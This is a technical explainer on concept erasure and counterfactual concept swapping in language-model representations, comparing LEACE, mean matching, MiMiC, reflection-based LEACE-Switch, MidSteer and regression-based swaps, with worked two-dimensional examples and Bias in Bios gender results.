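# Swapping a Concept in a Language Model's Representations Instead of Deleting It

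## What it means to swap a concept rather than delete it

A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, which it uses for all its further computation. This vector is the text's *representation*, and the model, or part of a model, that computes it is the *encoder*. Among other information, a representation carries *concepts*, which are labelled properties of the text, such as the gender of the person it describes. Each concept has several possible *concept values*, here female or male. Researchers edit concepts in two ways. An *erasure* changes the vectors so that predictors of a specified kind can no longer recover the value from them. A *swap* changes a vector into what it would have been if the value had been different. For example, it turns the vector for a man's biography into the vector the biography would have had if it described a woman. The result is a *counterfactual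 representation*, which stands in for the encoding of a text that nobody has written.

In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) show a gender swap and a gender erasure on the web biography of a Florida lawyer. The original says that Barry Wax made a list called Super Lawyers for 2017–2018 and that "He is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida." The researchers encoded the text as a vector, edited the vector, and passed it to an *inversion model*, which is trained to reconstruct a text from its representation. After a swap from male to female, the inversion model produced text about a "Ms. Wax" whose peers chose her for the list in 2016, and who represents clients in employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. After the erasure, it produced text about Barry Wax, a Super Lawyer in 2018, that described "His practice".

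The swap changed the title and the pronouns, as intended, but it also added a new year and four fields of law that the original never mentions. A stronger version of the swap, which pushes the vector further in the female direction, produced a "Ms. Barry" who works in family law and child custody. The inversion model caused some of these changes, since it alters numbers and places even when the vector hasn't been modified. It probably caused the new year, but it's harder to tell whether family law came from the inversion model or the swap. The ideal comparison is with a *true counterfactual*, a text that a person or a rule has rewritten so that only the concept differs. For Wax, only the first name would change and "He" would become "She". A swap can then be judged by how closely its vector matches the encoding of that text.

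Avitan and colleagues also asked five annotators to name the gender of the person in each text. After the swap from male to female, 86% of the annotations were female, compared with 10% for the originals. In the other direction, 82% were male, compared with 3%. The results of erasure were much less clear. For biographies that began as women's, 66% of the annotations were male, 26% female and 8% unclear. For men's biographies, 64% were male, 32% female and 4% unclear. These figures are somewhat noisy, because annotators disagreed with the dataset's label, or could not decide, on 3% to 15% of the unedited texts. Still, the texts generated from erased vectors rarely lacked a gender. An English biography normally needs a pronoun, so the inversion model has to produce one regardless of what the vector contains. This matters when erasure is used as an experiment, because no ordinary sentence corresponds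 to a deleted concept.

### What an erasure guarantees

Researchers test whether a representation carries a concept by training a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the concept's value from the vector. A concept is erased only relative to a class of probes. The best understood class is linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the coordinates and add a constant. Representations *linearly guard* a concept when no linear probe predicts its value better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this holds exactly when the mean vector is the same for every value of the concept.

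One half of the proof is easy. With a convex loss, a linear probe does at least as badly on the real vectors as it would if each vector were replaced by its group's mean. If the means are equal, the probe would receive the same input every time after this replacement, so it could only give a constant answer.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. For a concept with two values it takes a simple form. Let *d* be the difference between the two groups' means, *m* the overall mean, and *S* the pooled covariance, the matrix that records how the coordinates vary together within the groups. Then

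$$r(x) = x - d\,\frac{d^{\top}S^{-1}(x-m)}{d^{\top}S^{-1}d}$$

The fraction is a single number. It measures how far *x* lies from the overall mean in the direction of the concept, in units of *d*, after allowing for the correlations between coordinates. LEACE subtracts that many copies of *d*. To check that it works, feed in a group's mean: it differs from *m* by some multiple of *d*, the fraction returns exactly that multiple, and the mean lands on *m*. The other group's mean lands there too. (Using the covariance of all the vectors together instead of the pooled one gives the same map, because the extra term cancels in the ratio.)

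A small example shows what the covariance is for. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, *m* is the origin and *d* is (2, 0), so the concept shifts only the first coordinate. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. For a text at (1, 1), the fraction is one quarter, and LEACE moves the text to (0.5, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalise the means, but it would move the text to (0, 1), twice as far. The 0.5 that LEACE leaves in the first coordinate is the part predictable from the second coordinate, whose mean is the same in both groups.

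LEACE's guarantee is narrower than the word "erasure" suggests. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that it holds on the data used to fit the map but not automatically on new data, and that nonlinear probes may still recover the concept. They also note that equal means over the whole population do not imply equal means inside each class of a task, so gender may stay readable among nurses, or among surgeons, after LEACE has hidden it overall. They proved that when a task has two classes and is associated with the concept, no edit can equalize the means both overall and within each class while keeping any linear signal about the task. Suppose female and male nurses share one mean, and female and male surgeons share a different one. If women are more often nurses, the overall mean for women must then differ from the overall mean for men.

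### What a counterfactual asks for

A swap must produce the vector that a text would have had if the concept had been different, which is a stricter requirement than matching the other group's distribution. Suppose an edit replaces each man's vector with the vector of a woman drawn at random from the dataset. The edited vectors would have the same distribution as women's vectors, so no probe could tell the two sets apart. But the Florida lawyer's vector might be replaced with that of a nurse in Ohio, who is a woman but not his counterpart.

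The standard account of what is missing comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a structural model: a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors, and functions that fix each observed variable from the others and from the background. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes a counterfactual about a particular case in three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Infer the unobserved factors from what one has seen of this case.
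2. *Action.* Replace the function for the variable in question with the value one wants to imagine.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute everything else from the modified model, with the inferred factors in place.

For the biography, abduction means inferring from the text what besides gender shaped it, such as the career, the place and the writer's habits. Action sets gender to female, and prediction then generates the text, or its vector, again. The random replacement skips abduction.

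A guessing game in *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows why that step matters. A player wins a dollar for calling a fair coin correctly and loses one otherwise. Over many rounds, "heads" and "tails" win equally often, so an experiment that compares the average winnings from the two calls finds no effect. But in a single round, a player who called heads and won knows that tails would have lost. The win reveals that the coin landed heads (abduction), and changing the call to tails (action) then gives a loss (prediction).

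The averages don't determine the answer either. In another of Pearl's examples, a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen. One fair coin decides whether a match is struck, and a second decides whether oxygen is present. Forcing a match to be struck starts a fire half the time, whether the coins are independent or the second always copies the first. But suppose we know only that there was no fire. If the coins are independent, the probability that striking a match would have started one is one third, since oxygen is present in one of the three remaining combinations. If the second coin copies the first, the probability is zero, because no fire means there was no oxygen.

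In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish interventions on language models from counterfactuals. Editing a model's representations is an intervention, which produces a modified model that can generate new texts. A counterfactual is the text the modified model would have produced in place of a particular original text, given the same random draws. Two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals, so generating counterfactuals requires an added assumption about how the randomness enters. Ravfogel and colleagues assume Gumbel noise, and justify the choice by precedent and simplicity.

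A swap on representations needs assumptions of this sort too. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) splits the vector into a part that carries the linear information about the concept and a remainder. It explicitly assumes that the concept affects only the first part and that the vectors in each group follow a Gaussian distribution. Under these assumptions, the swap equals the average of the counterfactuals that Pearl's three steps allow. The first assumption matters most. If gender is spread through the vector in ways a linear split does not catch, the remainder of a man's vector still carries information about his gender after the swap.

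No formula settles whether Ms. Wax's family law practice is an error. If gender influences which field a lawyer enters, a female Wax might well have gone into family law, and the swap's output could be right about the world. The same output is a mistake when compared with a text in which only gender differs. The second standard is the usable one for testing, since someone can write such a text. It is also closer to a common use of swaps, checking whether a classifier would treat the same person differently. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness for individuals in this way and separates it from comparing different people from different groups.

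Older papers may use these terms differently. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) uses "counterfactual representation" for the output of an encoder trained to forget a concept, which is closer to what this report calls erasure.

### Why one would want a swap

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows why one might swap a concept rather than erase it. Erasure suits a concept like gender, which one may want a model to ignore. But if one erases toxicity from a model's vectors, the model may lose the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, without being pushed to write harmless text. It might even write toxic text more often. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but the geometry supports it. LEACE moves both groups to a common mean that lies between them, so harmless vectors shift some way towards the toxic ones. The swaps that Singh and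 colleagues study move only the toxic vectors, to where the harmless ones already are. Since the two groups then share a mean, such a swap also satisfies the condition for linear guardedness.

The other reason to swap a concept is that it explains a classifier's output in more detail. Comparing the output before and after an erasure gives one overall effect for the concept, while a swap gives an effect for each pair of values, as Lemberger and Saillenfest stress. They swapped concepts in restaurant reviews, where the remarks on food could be positive, negative or absent, and recorded the change in the star rating that a classifier predicted. Turning negative remarks on food into positive ones raised the rating by 2.15 stars on average. Turning negative into absent raised it by 0.86, and turning positive into absent lowered it by 0.57. Reviews that people had rewritten gave effects that had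 the same signs and ranked in the same order by size. For a concept with more than two values, such as race, this breakdown identifies which group a classifier disadvantages.

Rewriting the texts themselves could give the same breakdown. In 2021 Feder and colleagues considered it intractable in most cases to generate a text that differed in only one concept. Language models can now do much of that work, so the objection applies to fewer cases. Lemberger and Saillenfest recommend editing the vector instead when rewriting would cost too much or the altered text would make no sense.

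A map can swap a concept by adding a constant vector to each representation, matching the target group's spread, or reflecting each representation across the midpoint between the groups. *MidSteer* (2026) extends the mathematics of LEACE from erasing a concept to swapping it.

### The biographies behind most of the evidence

The Barry Wax example comes from Bias in Bios, the dataset on which researchers have tested many of these methods. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (*Bias in Bios*, 2019) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with two capitalised words followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the 28 most frequent occupations, and removed duplicates. That left 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or pieces of words). Professors account for 118,400 of them and rappers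 for 1,406. The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, so the researchers removed that sentence and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest.

The copy in use today is slightly smaller because some of the pages are no longer online. Lemberger and Saillenfest give its size as 399,423, which would make it larger than the original. Their training, validation and test portions add up to 393,423, which is presumably correct.

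The gender label comes from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues reasoned that people usually write their own web biographies, in the third person, so "he" or "she" probably reflects how the subject identifies. They could not confirm who wrote any given text. They also say that a binary label misses important aspects of gender and erases people who do not fit it. With only two labels, a swap can only move a biography from one group to the other, so this data cannot be used to test what a swap would do to the biography of someone who goes by "they".

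The usual measure of bias comes from the same paper. The true positive rate gap, or *TPR gap*, is the difference between two groups in how often a classifier recognises members of a class. If it recognises 80% of the male surgeons and 70% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons is ten percentage points. Researchers summarise the 28 gaps by their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap.

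Deleting the obvious words does not remove gender from these texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", but classifiers trained on the remaining text still showed smaller but significant gender gaps that correlated with the proportion of women in each occupation. This is partly because occupation and gender are correlated in the data. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis on bias in language models, reports that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. Because the women's group has more nurses and fewer surgeons, a map fitted to make men's vectors resemble women's can carry some of that occupational difference into the vector for a lawyer's biography.

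## Choosing a map: shifting, matching the spread and reflecting

Like LEACE, most swaps are affine maps, and three are in common use. Mean matching shifts one group onto the other, mean-and-covariance matching also adjusts the spread, and reflection flips each vector across the boundary between the groups. With two equally large groups, all three send the average vector of one group to the average vector of the other, but they send nearly every other vector to different places.

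Suppose, for example, that vectors have two coordinates and the dataset consists of two groups of equal size. The source group, whose texts need a swap, has mean (0, 0), with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The target group has mean (3, 1) and variances 4 and 1. The coordinates are uncorrelated within each group. The table shows where each map sends a source text with the vector (1, 2), with LEACE for comparison.

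| Map | Source mean (0, 0) | Target mean (3, 1) | Source text (1, 2) | Source group's variances afterwards | Mean squared movement of source texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | (3, 1) | stays | (4, 3) | 1 and 4 | 10 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | (3, 1) | stays | (5, 2) | 4 and 1 | 12 |
| Reflection | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | stays | 2.08 and 2.92 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | stays | 0.37 and 3.33 | 3.8 |

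### Mean matching

Mean matching needs only the average vector of each group in some labelled training texts. Subtract the source average from the target average, and add the difference *d* to every source vector:

$$r(x) = x + d, \qquad d = \mu_t - \mu_s$$

Target vectors do not move. In the example, *d* is (3, 1), so the source mean moves to (3, 1) and the text at (1, 2) moves to (4, 3).

Singh and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that an affine map can make to align the means while moving only the source group. Any such map must move the source vectors by *d* on average. The mean squared movement equals the squared length of *d* plus the variance of the movement across texts, and that variance is zero when every text moves by exactly *d*. Here the mean squared movement is therefore 3² + 1² = 10.

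EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives a reason to shift along the difference in means, *d*, rather than another direction such as the weights of a probe, when the labels may not match the model's own version of the concept. If the model computes a score for the concept from the vector using unknown weights, and we assume only that this score predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then adding *d* always raises the score, and *d* is the direction with the best worst case over the possible weights. In the example, the model might use the weights (−1, 4), which give the source mean a score of 0 and the target mean a score of 1. Adding (3, 1) raises the score by 1, while a shift along the first coordinate alone, where the groups differ most, would lower it.

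Mean matching changes only the source group's mean, so the group's variances, correlations and distances between texts stay the same. Linear probes can no longer separate the two groups, but a probe that responds to spread still can. If both groups in the example are Gaussian, the best probe tests whether a vector lies further from (3, 1) in the second coordinate than in the first. It identifies the original group 70% of the time.

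### Matching the spread as well

The source group's standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the text at (1, 2) is one standard deviation above its group's average in both coordinates. After moving to (4, 3), it is half a standard deviation above the target average in the first coordinate and two above it in the second. A source text at (0, 4), two standard deviations from the source average, moves to (3, 5), four standard deviations from the target average.

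Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, object to constant shifts for this reason. A shift can push a vector outside the range that occurred in training, and the model may then behave in unwanted ways. They compared toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, and found that the standard deviations differ.

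Mean-and-covariance matching corrects the spread. Singh and colleagues named it *MiMiC*, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". Let *S*<sub>s</sub> and *S*<sub>t</sub> be the covariance matrices of the source and target groups. The map is

$$r(x) = Wx + b, \qquad W = S_s^{-1/2}\left(S_s^{1/2}\, S_t\, S_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} S_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s$$

where the power ½ stands for the matrix square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives the original when multiplied by itself. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, *W* multiplies each coordinate by the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. In the example the factors are 2 and ½, and *b* is (3, 1) because the source mean is the origin. The text at (1, 2) becomes (2, 1) after the multiplication and (5, 2) after the addition. It is again one standard deviation above average in both coordinates,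 now within the target group.

The formula holds in general because the covariance of the moved group, *W S*<sub>s</sub> *W*, equals *S*<sub>t</sub>. In this product, the inner factors of *S*<sub>s</sub> cancel, and the two large square roots multiply to give *S*<sub>s</sub><sup>1/2</sup> *S*<sub>t</sub> *S*<sub>s</sub><sup>1/2</sup>. The outer factors then cancel the *S*<sub>s</sub><sup>1/2</sup> on each side, leaving *S*<sub>t</sub>.

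Other matrices reproduce the target's covariance too. Multiplying the second coordinate by −½ instead of ½ gives the same variances but sends the text to (5, 0), as if a text above average in one group had to be below average in the other. MiMiC excludes this by choosing the matrix with the smallest mean squared movement, which is 12 here, against 20 for the flipped version. (Singh and colleagues' proof treats the problem as convex, which it is not: the average of these two matrices no longer gives the right covariance. The formula is still correct, because it is a known solution from optimal transport.)

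Optimal transport studies how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. When both distributions are Gaussian, the solution is MiMiC's map. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, note that *W* is the only positive definite matrix that turns one covariance into the other, and that when the groups have the same covariance, *W* is the identity and the map is a plain shift. Mean matching is therefore the optimal transport between Gaussians that differ only in their means. If the groups are not Gaussian, MiMiC still matches their means and covariances, but other differences, such as clusters, can remain.

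For vectors with 768 dimensions, mean matching requires estimating 768 averages for each group, while MiMiC also requires estimating 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. MiMiC's formula inverts the source covariance, which is impossible if the training texts do not vary in some direction. This always happens when there are no more texts than dimensions. Singh and colleagues assume that the covariances are invertible, and they reduced the vectors of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to 768 dimensions before fitting.

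Even when the inverse exists, MiMiC can amplify noise in directions with very little variance. Suppose the estimated variance in some direction is 0.0001 for the source and 0.01 for the target. MiMiC then stretches the source tenfold in that direction, where most of the variation may be noise. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a small constant to every variance before computing *W*. Adding 0.01 reduces the factor from 10 to about 1.4. The map then matches the covariances only approximately, and as the constant grows, *W* approaches the identity and MiMiC turns into mean matching.

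Rodríguez and colleagues avoid using the full covariance by treating each coordinate separately. They sort each coordinate's source and target values, pair them by rank, and fit a straight line through the pairs. In the example, this gives the same factors as MiMiC, 2 and ½, because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the method would not match the correlations. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, Rodríguez and colleagues leave values outside the range of the training sample unchanged, because a map fitted on a few hundred sentences is least reliable there.

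### Reflecting instead of shifting

LEACE subtracts a vector's component in the direction of the concept. *MidSteer* proves that subtracting it twice gives the best affine reflection, which the paper calls *LEACE-Switch*. In the notation of the previous section, where *m* is the overall mean and *S* the pooled covariance,

$$r(x) = x - 2d\,\frac{d^{\top}S^{-1}(x-m)}{d^{\top}S^{-1}d}$$

In the example, *m* is (1.5, 0.5) and the pooled variances are both 2.5, so *S* cancels. The fraction becomes [3(*x*₁ − 1.5) + (*x*₂ − 0.5)] / 10, which is −½ at the source mean. LEACE therefore adds half of *d* and moves the source mean to (1.5, 0.5). The reflection adds all of *d* and moves it to (3, 1). For the text at (1, 2), the two terms in the numerator are −1.5 and 1.5, which cancel, so neither map moves the text.

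The text's vector lies on the midplane, the set of points where the fraction is zero. It is equally far from both group means, and if the groups are Gaussian, a text with this vector is equally likely to come from either. The vector therefore doesn't indicate a concept value to flip. But if the text is plainly about a man, rewriting it to be about a woman would change the words and almost certainly the vector too. If the vector would change, a map that doesn't move it is wrong.

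LEACE-Switch reverses the covariance between the vectors and the concept label, and it makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that does so. Applying it twice restores the original vector, and it preserves the mean and covariance of the whole dataset. But it does not give each group the other's covariance. In the example, the reflected source group has variances of 2.08 and 2.92 and a covariance of −1.44 between the coordinates, while the target group has variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 0.

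The mirror is not always at right angles to *d*. In the previous section's example with correlated coordinates, LEACE moved the text at (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). LEACE-Switch moves it twice as far, to (0, 1). A mirror at right angles to *d* would send it to (−1, 1), because it would also flip the part of the first coordinate predictable from the second. *MidSteer* proves that the two mirrors coincide for standardised vectors, whose coordinates have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation. They also coincide in the running example, where the pooled variances are equal and the coordinates are uncorrelated within the groups.

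Group sizes matter when fitting a reflection, because the mirror passes through the overall mean, which is the midpoint between the two group means only when the groups are equally large. If 80% of the texts in the example belonged to the source group, the overall mean would be (0.6, 0.2). The reflection would then move the source mean only to (1.2, 0.4), short of the target mean, and would move the target mean past the source mean to (−1.8, −0.6). Fitting on a balanced sample avoids this. The problem is minor for Bias in Bios. Men make up 52% of the biographies, so the reflection moves the average man's vector 96% of the way to the average woman's.

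Reflection also suits only concepts with two values. With three or more, LEACE-Switch sends each group's mean to the opposite side of the overall mean, where there is generally no other group. Mean matching and MiMiC can handle more than two values because one can fit a separate map for each pair.

Swapping by reflection is older than LEACE. *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* (Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues, 2020) used it on word vectors to turn "king" into "queen" and back. The standard method at the time added or subtracted a difference vector, such as the one between "man" and "woman", which requires knowing whether the word is male, female or neither. A reflection uses the same formula in both directions, and it leaves a word like "person" unchanged if its vector lies on the mirror.

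Ishibashi and colleagues learned the mirror from pairs of words and tested it on 12 male–female pairs. With word2vec vectors, a single mirror found the right counterpart 20.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for adding or subtracting a difference vector when each word's gender was supplied. But the mirror left 99.8% of genderless words unchanged. They attribute the low accuracy to pairs that don't share a midplane. For example, "actress" is always feminine but "actor" is often neutral, so the midpoint between them lies off the mirror that suits "king" and "queen". Letting the mirror vary with the word raised accuracy to 41.7%, but applying the map twice might then not return the original vector. The test is tiny and word vectors are not representations of whole texts, but a single mirror for biographies also assumes that the midpoints of all pairs lie on it.

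### When most texts have neither value

LEACE-Switch assumes that every text in the dataset has one of two concept values, and that each value should be replaced with the other. Both assumptions fail in *MidSteer*'s example of replacing horses with motorcycles. Most texts are about neither, and a user who wants horses replaced with motorcycles does not usually want the reverse.

Fitting LEACE-Switch to horse texts versus all other texts produces a map that moves horses to the far side of the overall mean, where there may be no particular concept. If the map is fitted to horse and motorcycle texts alone, it turns horses into motorcycles but also turns motorcycles into horses.

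The replacement, a map also named MidSteer, uses two labels. *Z*₁ records whether a text has the source concept and *Z*₂ whether it has the target concept. Where LEACE-Switch requires the covariance with a single label to change sign, MidSteer requires

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2)$$

After the edit, the vectors must vary with the source label in the way the original vectors varied with the target label. MidSteer is the affine map that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change over the whole collection of texts. For one source and one target concept, the paper's matrix formula reduces to

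$$r(x) = x + (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_1}$$

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the covariances of the original vectors with the two labels, and Σ and *m* are the covariance and mean of the whole collection. The fraction measures how much of the source concept a vector contains. The map subtracts that much of *c*₁ and adds the same amount of *c*₂. If *c*₂ is zero, the formula becomes LEACE.

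Suppose the two groups are now small, equal-sized parts of a huge collection with mean (1, 2), whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Relative to that mean, the source mean is at (−1, −2) and the target mean is at (2, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the target mean contains none of the source concept. MidSteer moves the source mean to (3, 1) and leaves the target mean in place. It also leaves the text at (1, 2) unchanged, this time because that text is at the collection's mean.

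In this example, MidSteer leaves the target mean in place, but it would move a target mean that lay partly in the source direction. Because the map is affine, it also moves texts on the far side of the centre in the opposite direction. A text at (2, 4) carries minus one unit of the source concept, so MidSteer moves it to (−1, 3), away from the target group. MidSteer therefore can't guarantee that each unrelated text stays in place, only that the total change is as small as the constraint allows.

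When the two values cover the whole dataset, as female and male do in Bias in Bios, *c*₂ is exactly −*c*₁ and MidSteer becomes LEACE-Switch. A map in one direction only requires a broader dataset that includes texts with neither value. The map also depends on how common each concept is, because the covariance with a label equals the concept's frequency times the distance of its mean from the overall mean. If target texts were twice as common as source texts, the source mean would land at (5, 0) instead of (3, 1). Using the same number of texts for each concept prevents this.

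MidSteer also requires *c*₁ to be nonzero, so the source concept must have some linear correlation with the model's representations at the chosen layer. *MidSteer* estimates the covariances with the labels from 1,000 samples and the covariance of the collection from 50,000. The larger computation took under 30 minutes for Qwen2.5 14B, a language model from Alibaba, and is needed only once per model. Each new pair of concepts then takes about a minute.

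A user should also check what the strength setting does in each method. In the LEACE family, a strength of 1 erases the concept, 2 swaps it, and anything higher exaggerates the new value. In MidSteer, a strength of 1 swaps the concept completely.

### Knowing which texts to move

Mean matching and MiMiC move the vectors of source texts and leave those of target texts unchanged, so anyone using them must know which group a text belongs to. New texts don't come with that label, so Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender from a biography's vector, with 96.8% accuracy on development data, and moved the vectors it classified as male.

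For the remaining 3.2%, a man's vector may stay where it is, or a woman's may move a further *d* beyond the women's average. In the example, mean matching would move a mislabelled text at the target mean from (3, 1) to (6, 2). The mistakes are likely to concentrate near the boundary. A classifier given only the vector (1, 2) can do no better than chance, and its prediction determines whether the text moves to (4, 3) or stays where it is.

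If the text is available, it is a better source for the label. The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from pronouns, so a rule based on the pronouns would recover the labels almost perfectly. During text generation, there may be no finished text to use. In that setting, Singh and colleagues moved a vector if it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean, and found that this simpler rule worked better than a classifier.

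Many steering methods, which edit a model's internal vectors while it writes, ignore the label and add the same shift to every vector. This pushes vectors that already have the target value past it. A reflection needs labels only for fitting. Once fitted, it moves each vector according to the concept value that vector already has, so the same map works in both directions. *MidSteer* points out that affine maps applied to every vector can also be multiplied into the model's weights, so they add no computation. This is not possible for a map that must first check a label.

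However, a label makes a smaller edit possible. EleutherAI worked out the best linear erasure when every text's true label is known. For two equally large groups, it moves each vector by half of *d* towards the other group, whereas mean matching moves one group by all of *d*. In the example, the mean squared movement over both groups is 2.5 for this erasure and 5 for LEACE. This erasure moves the text at (1, 2) to (2.5, 2.5), while LEACE doesn't move it.

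An edit that depends on the true label can leave a trace of that label in the vector. For instance, if all the original vectors lay on a fine grid, shifting one group could move it off the grid, and a flexible probe could detect that. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on the edited vectors often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the originals. The same reasoning applies to mean matching and MiMiC when they use true labels. It doesn't apply in the same way when a classifier predicts the label from the vector, because the edited vector then depends only on the original and can't contain new information. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE if someone will train a deep network on the edited vectors.

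### Is matching the right aim?

*MidSteer* argues that matching distributions and switching a concept are different aims. MiMiC changes any property whose spread differs between the groups, whether or not the concept is responsible. If the women's biographies in a dataset happened to vary more in length than the men's, MiMiC would exaggerate differences in length among the men's biographies it moves. In the running example, it moves the text at (1, 2) by (4, 0), although the group means differ along (3, 1). MidSteer and LEACE-Switch move vectors only along one fixed direction, which is set by the vectors' covariances with the labels.

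The objection is fair, but it also applies to the other maps. Occupational differences between women and men in Bias in Bios affect the covariances that MidSteer uses as well as the difference between the group means. Adjusting the spread gives these differences another way to affect the map. *MidSteer* also says that the matching approach relies on Gaussian assumptions, which is only partly right. MiMiC matches the means and covariances of any two groups with invertible covariances. The groups need to be Gaussian only for it to match their full distributions.

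Matching the spread keeps the edited vectors within the range of real ones and removes traces that nonlinear probes could use. If the groups in the example are Gaussian, the probe's accuracy falls from 70% after mean matching to 50% after MiMiC. Singh and colleagues also proved that after MiMiC, texts are on average no closer, in squared distance, to texts from their own group than to texts from the other. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Mean matching also meets it in the example, because the variances add up to 5 in both groups.

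But even a perfect match of distributions doesn't determine where an individual text should go. Suppose both groups were Gaussian with variance 2.5 in each coordinate. Mean matching and reflection would then both turn the source distribution exactly into the target distribution, and no probe could tell either result from the target. Yet mean matching would move (1, 2) to (4, 3), while reflection would leave it in place. The maps differ because they rest on different assumptions about what stays fixed when the concept changes. Mean matching keeps the text's offset from its group's average, while reflection flips the concept component and keeps everything else. MiMiC keeps the offset in units of the group's spread. Only a comparison with true counterfactuals can show which assumption is closest for a given encoder and concept.

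Matching more of the distribution doesn't always change much in practice either. Abdullaev and colleagues developed CHaRS for concepts that take several forms, such as toxicity, which includes insults and threats. It splits each group into clusters, pairs them by optimal transport, and moves each vector by a blend of the shifts of nearby clusters. They left out the covariances, which are noisy in high dimensions, to keep the method stable. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proved that the clusters' shifts, weighted by cluster size, always average to *d*. This is because the pairing moves all of the source group onto all of the target group, so the average start is the source mean and the average end is the target mean. CHaRS can therefore differ from mean matching only by shifting some vectors differently from others.

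Makarov compared CHaRS, at its usual settings, with a plain mean shift at every layer of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, and found the two methods statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and fluency. A version of CHaRS with 32 clusters and sharper distinctions did better. At three times the normal strength, the plain shift removed 76–85% of the toxicity, and this version left 37–39% less toxicity than the shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. A nearly constant map built from the same clusters also beat the plain shift, by 14–30%, so part of the gain may come from a better overall direction and not from treating vectors individually. Tripling the strength also moves vectors far past the target group, so the result is better evidence about suppressing toxicity than about producing an accurate counterfactual.

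## Building a swap out of an erasure

The maps in the previous section take a vector directly from one group to the other. A second family of methods starts with an erasure. A man's biography and its female counterpart should differ only in gender, so erasing only gender would give both the same vector. A swap can therefore erase the old value of the concept and then insert the new one.

### Predicting the part that carries the concept

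Lemberger and Saillenfest split each vector into two parts. The *remainder* lies along the directions in which the groups' averages differ. Gender has one such direction, and in general a concept has one fewer than its number of values. The *kept part* is at right angles to these directions, so its average is the same in every group and it contains no linear information about the concept.

The swap leaves the kept part alone and predicts a new remainder from it. To make the prediction, Lemberger and Saillenfest fit a linear regression to the texts that have the target value. If *x*<sup>⊥</sup> is the kept part, and *W*<sub>t</sub> and *b*<sub>t</sub> are the regression's coefficients for the target value, then

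$$r(x) = x^{\perp} + \left(W_t\,x^{\perp} + b_t\right)$$

In the two-group example, the group means differ along (3, 1), and (−1, 3) is at right angles to that. The number *a* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ therefore describes a text's remainder, and *b* = −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ describes its kept part. For the text at (1, 2), both equal 5. In the target group, *a* averages 10 and *b* averages 0, the variance of *b* is 13, and the covariance of the two is −9. The regression therefore predicts

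$$a = 10 - \tfrac{9}{13}\,b$$

which is 6.54 for this text. Converting *a* = 6.54 and *b* = 5 back to the original coordinates gives (1.46, 2.15). Mean matching moved the same text to (4, 3), MiMiC moved it to (5, 2), and the reflection left it in place.

The text's own remainder does not affect the result. The swap moves every source text with *b* = 5 to (1.46, 2.15), whatever its value of *a*, so it cannot be undone. Applying the source group's regression to (1.46, 2.15) gives (−0.14, 1.62) rather than (1, 2).

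The formula needs only the target value, not a label for the text it edits. It still moves a text that already has the target value, because the regression replaces that text's remainder too. But the text does not overshoot the target group, as it would under a constant shift. A concept with several values needs one regression per value instead of one map per pair of values.

The choice of a right-angled split matters less than it seems. LEACE usually removes the concept at a slant, but as *LEACE* explains, linear guardedness only dictates which directions a projection must remove, and leaves open where the projected vectors end up. Both erasures remove the direction *d*, so their outputs contain the same information, and ordinary least squares would produce the same swap from either. (Lemberger and Saillenfest penalised large coefficients, which could cause small differences.)

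They also tried the method on GloVe, a set of vectors for single words, and looked up the word nearest to each swapped vector. "He" became "she" and "bridesmaids" became "groomsmen", but "dress" became "jersey" and "feminist" became "marxist". They picked words with obvious gender associations, so the list illustrates the method but doesn't measure its accuracy.

### The causal model behind the regression

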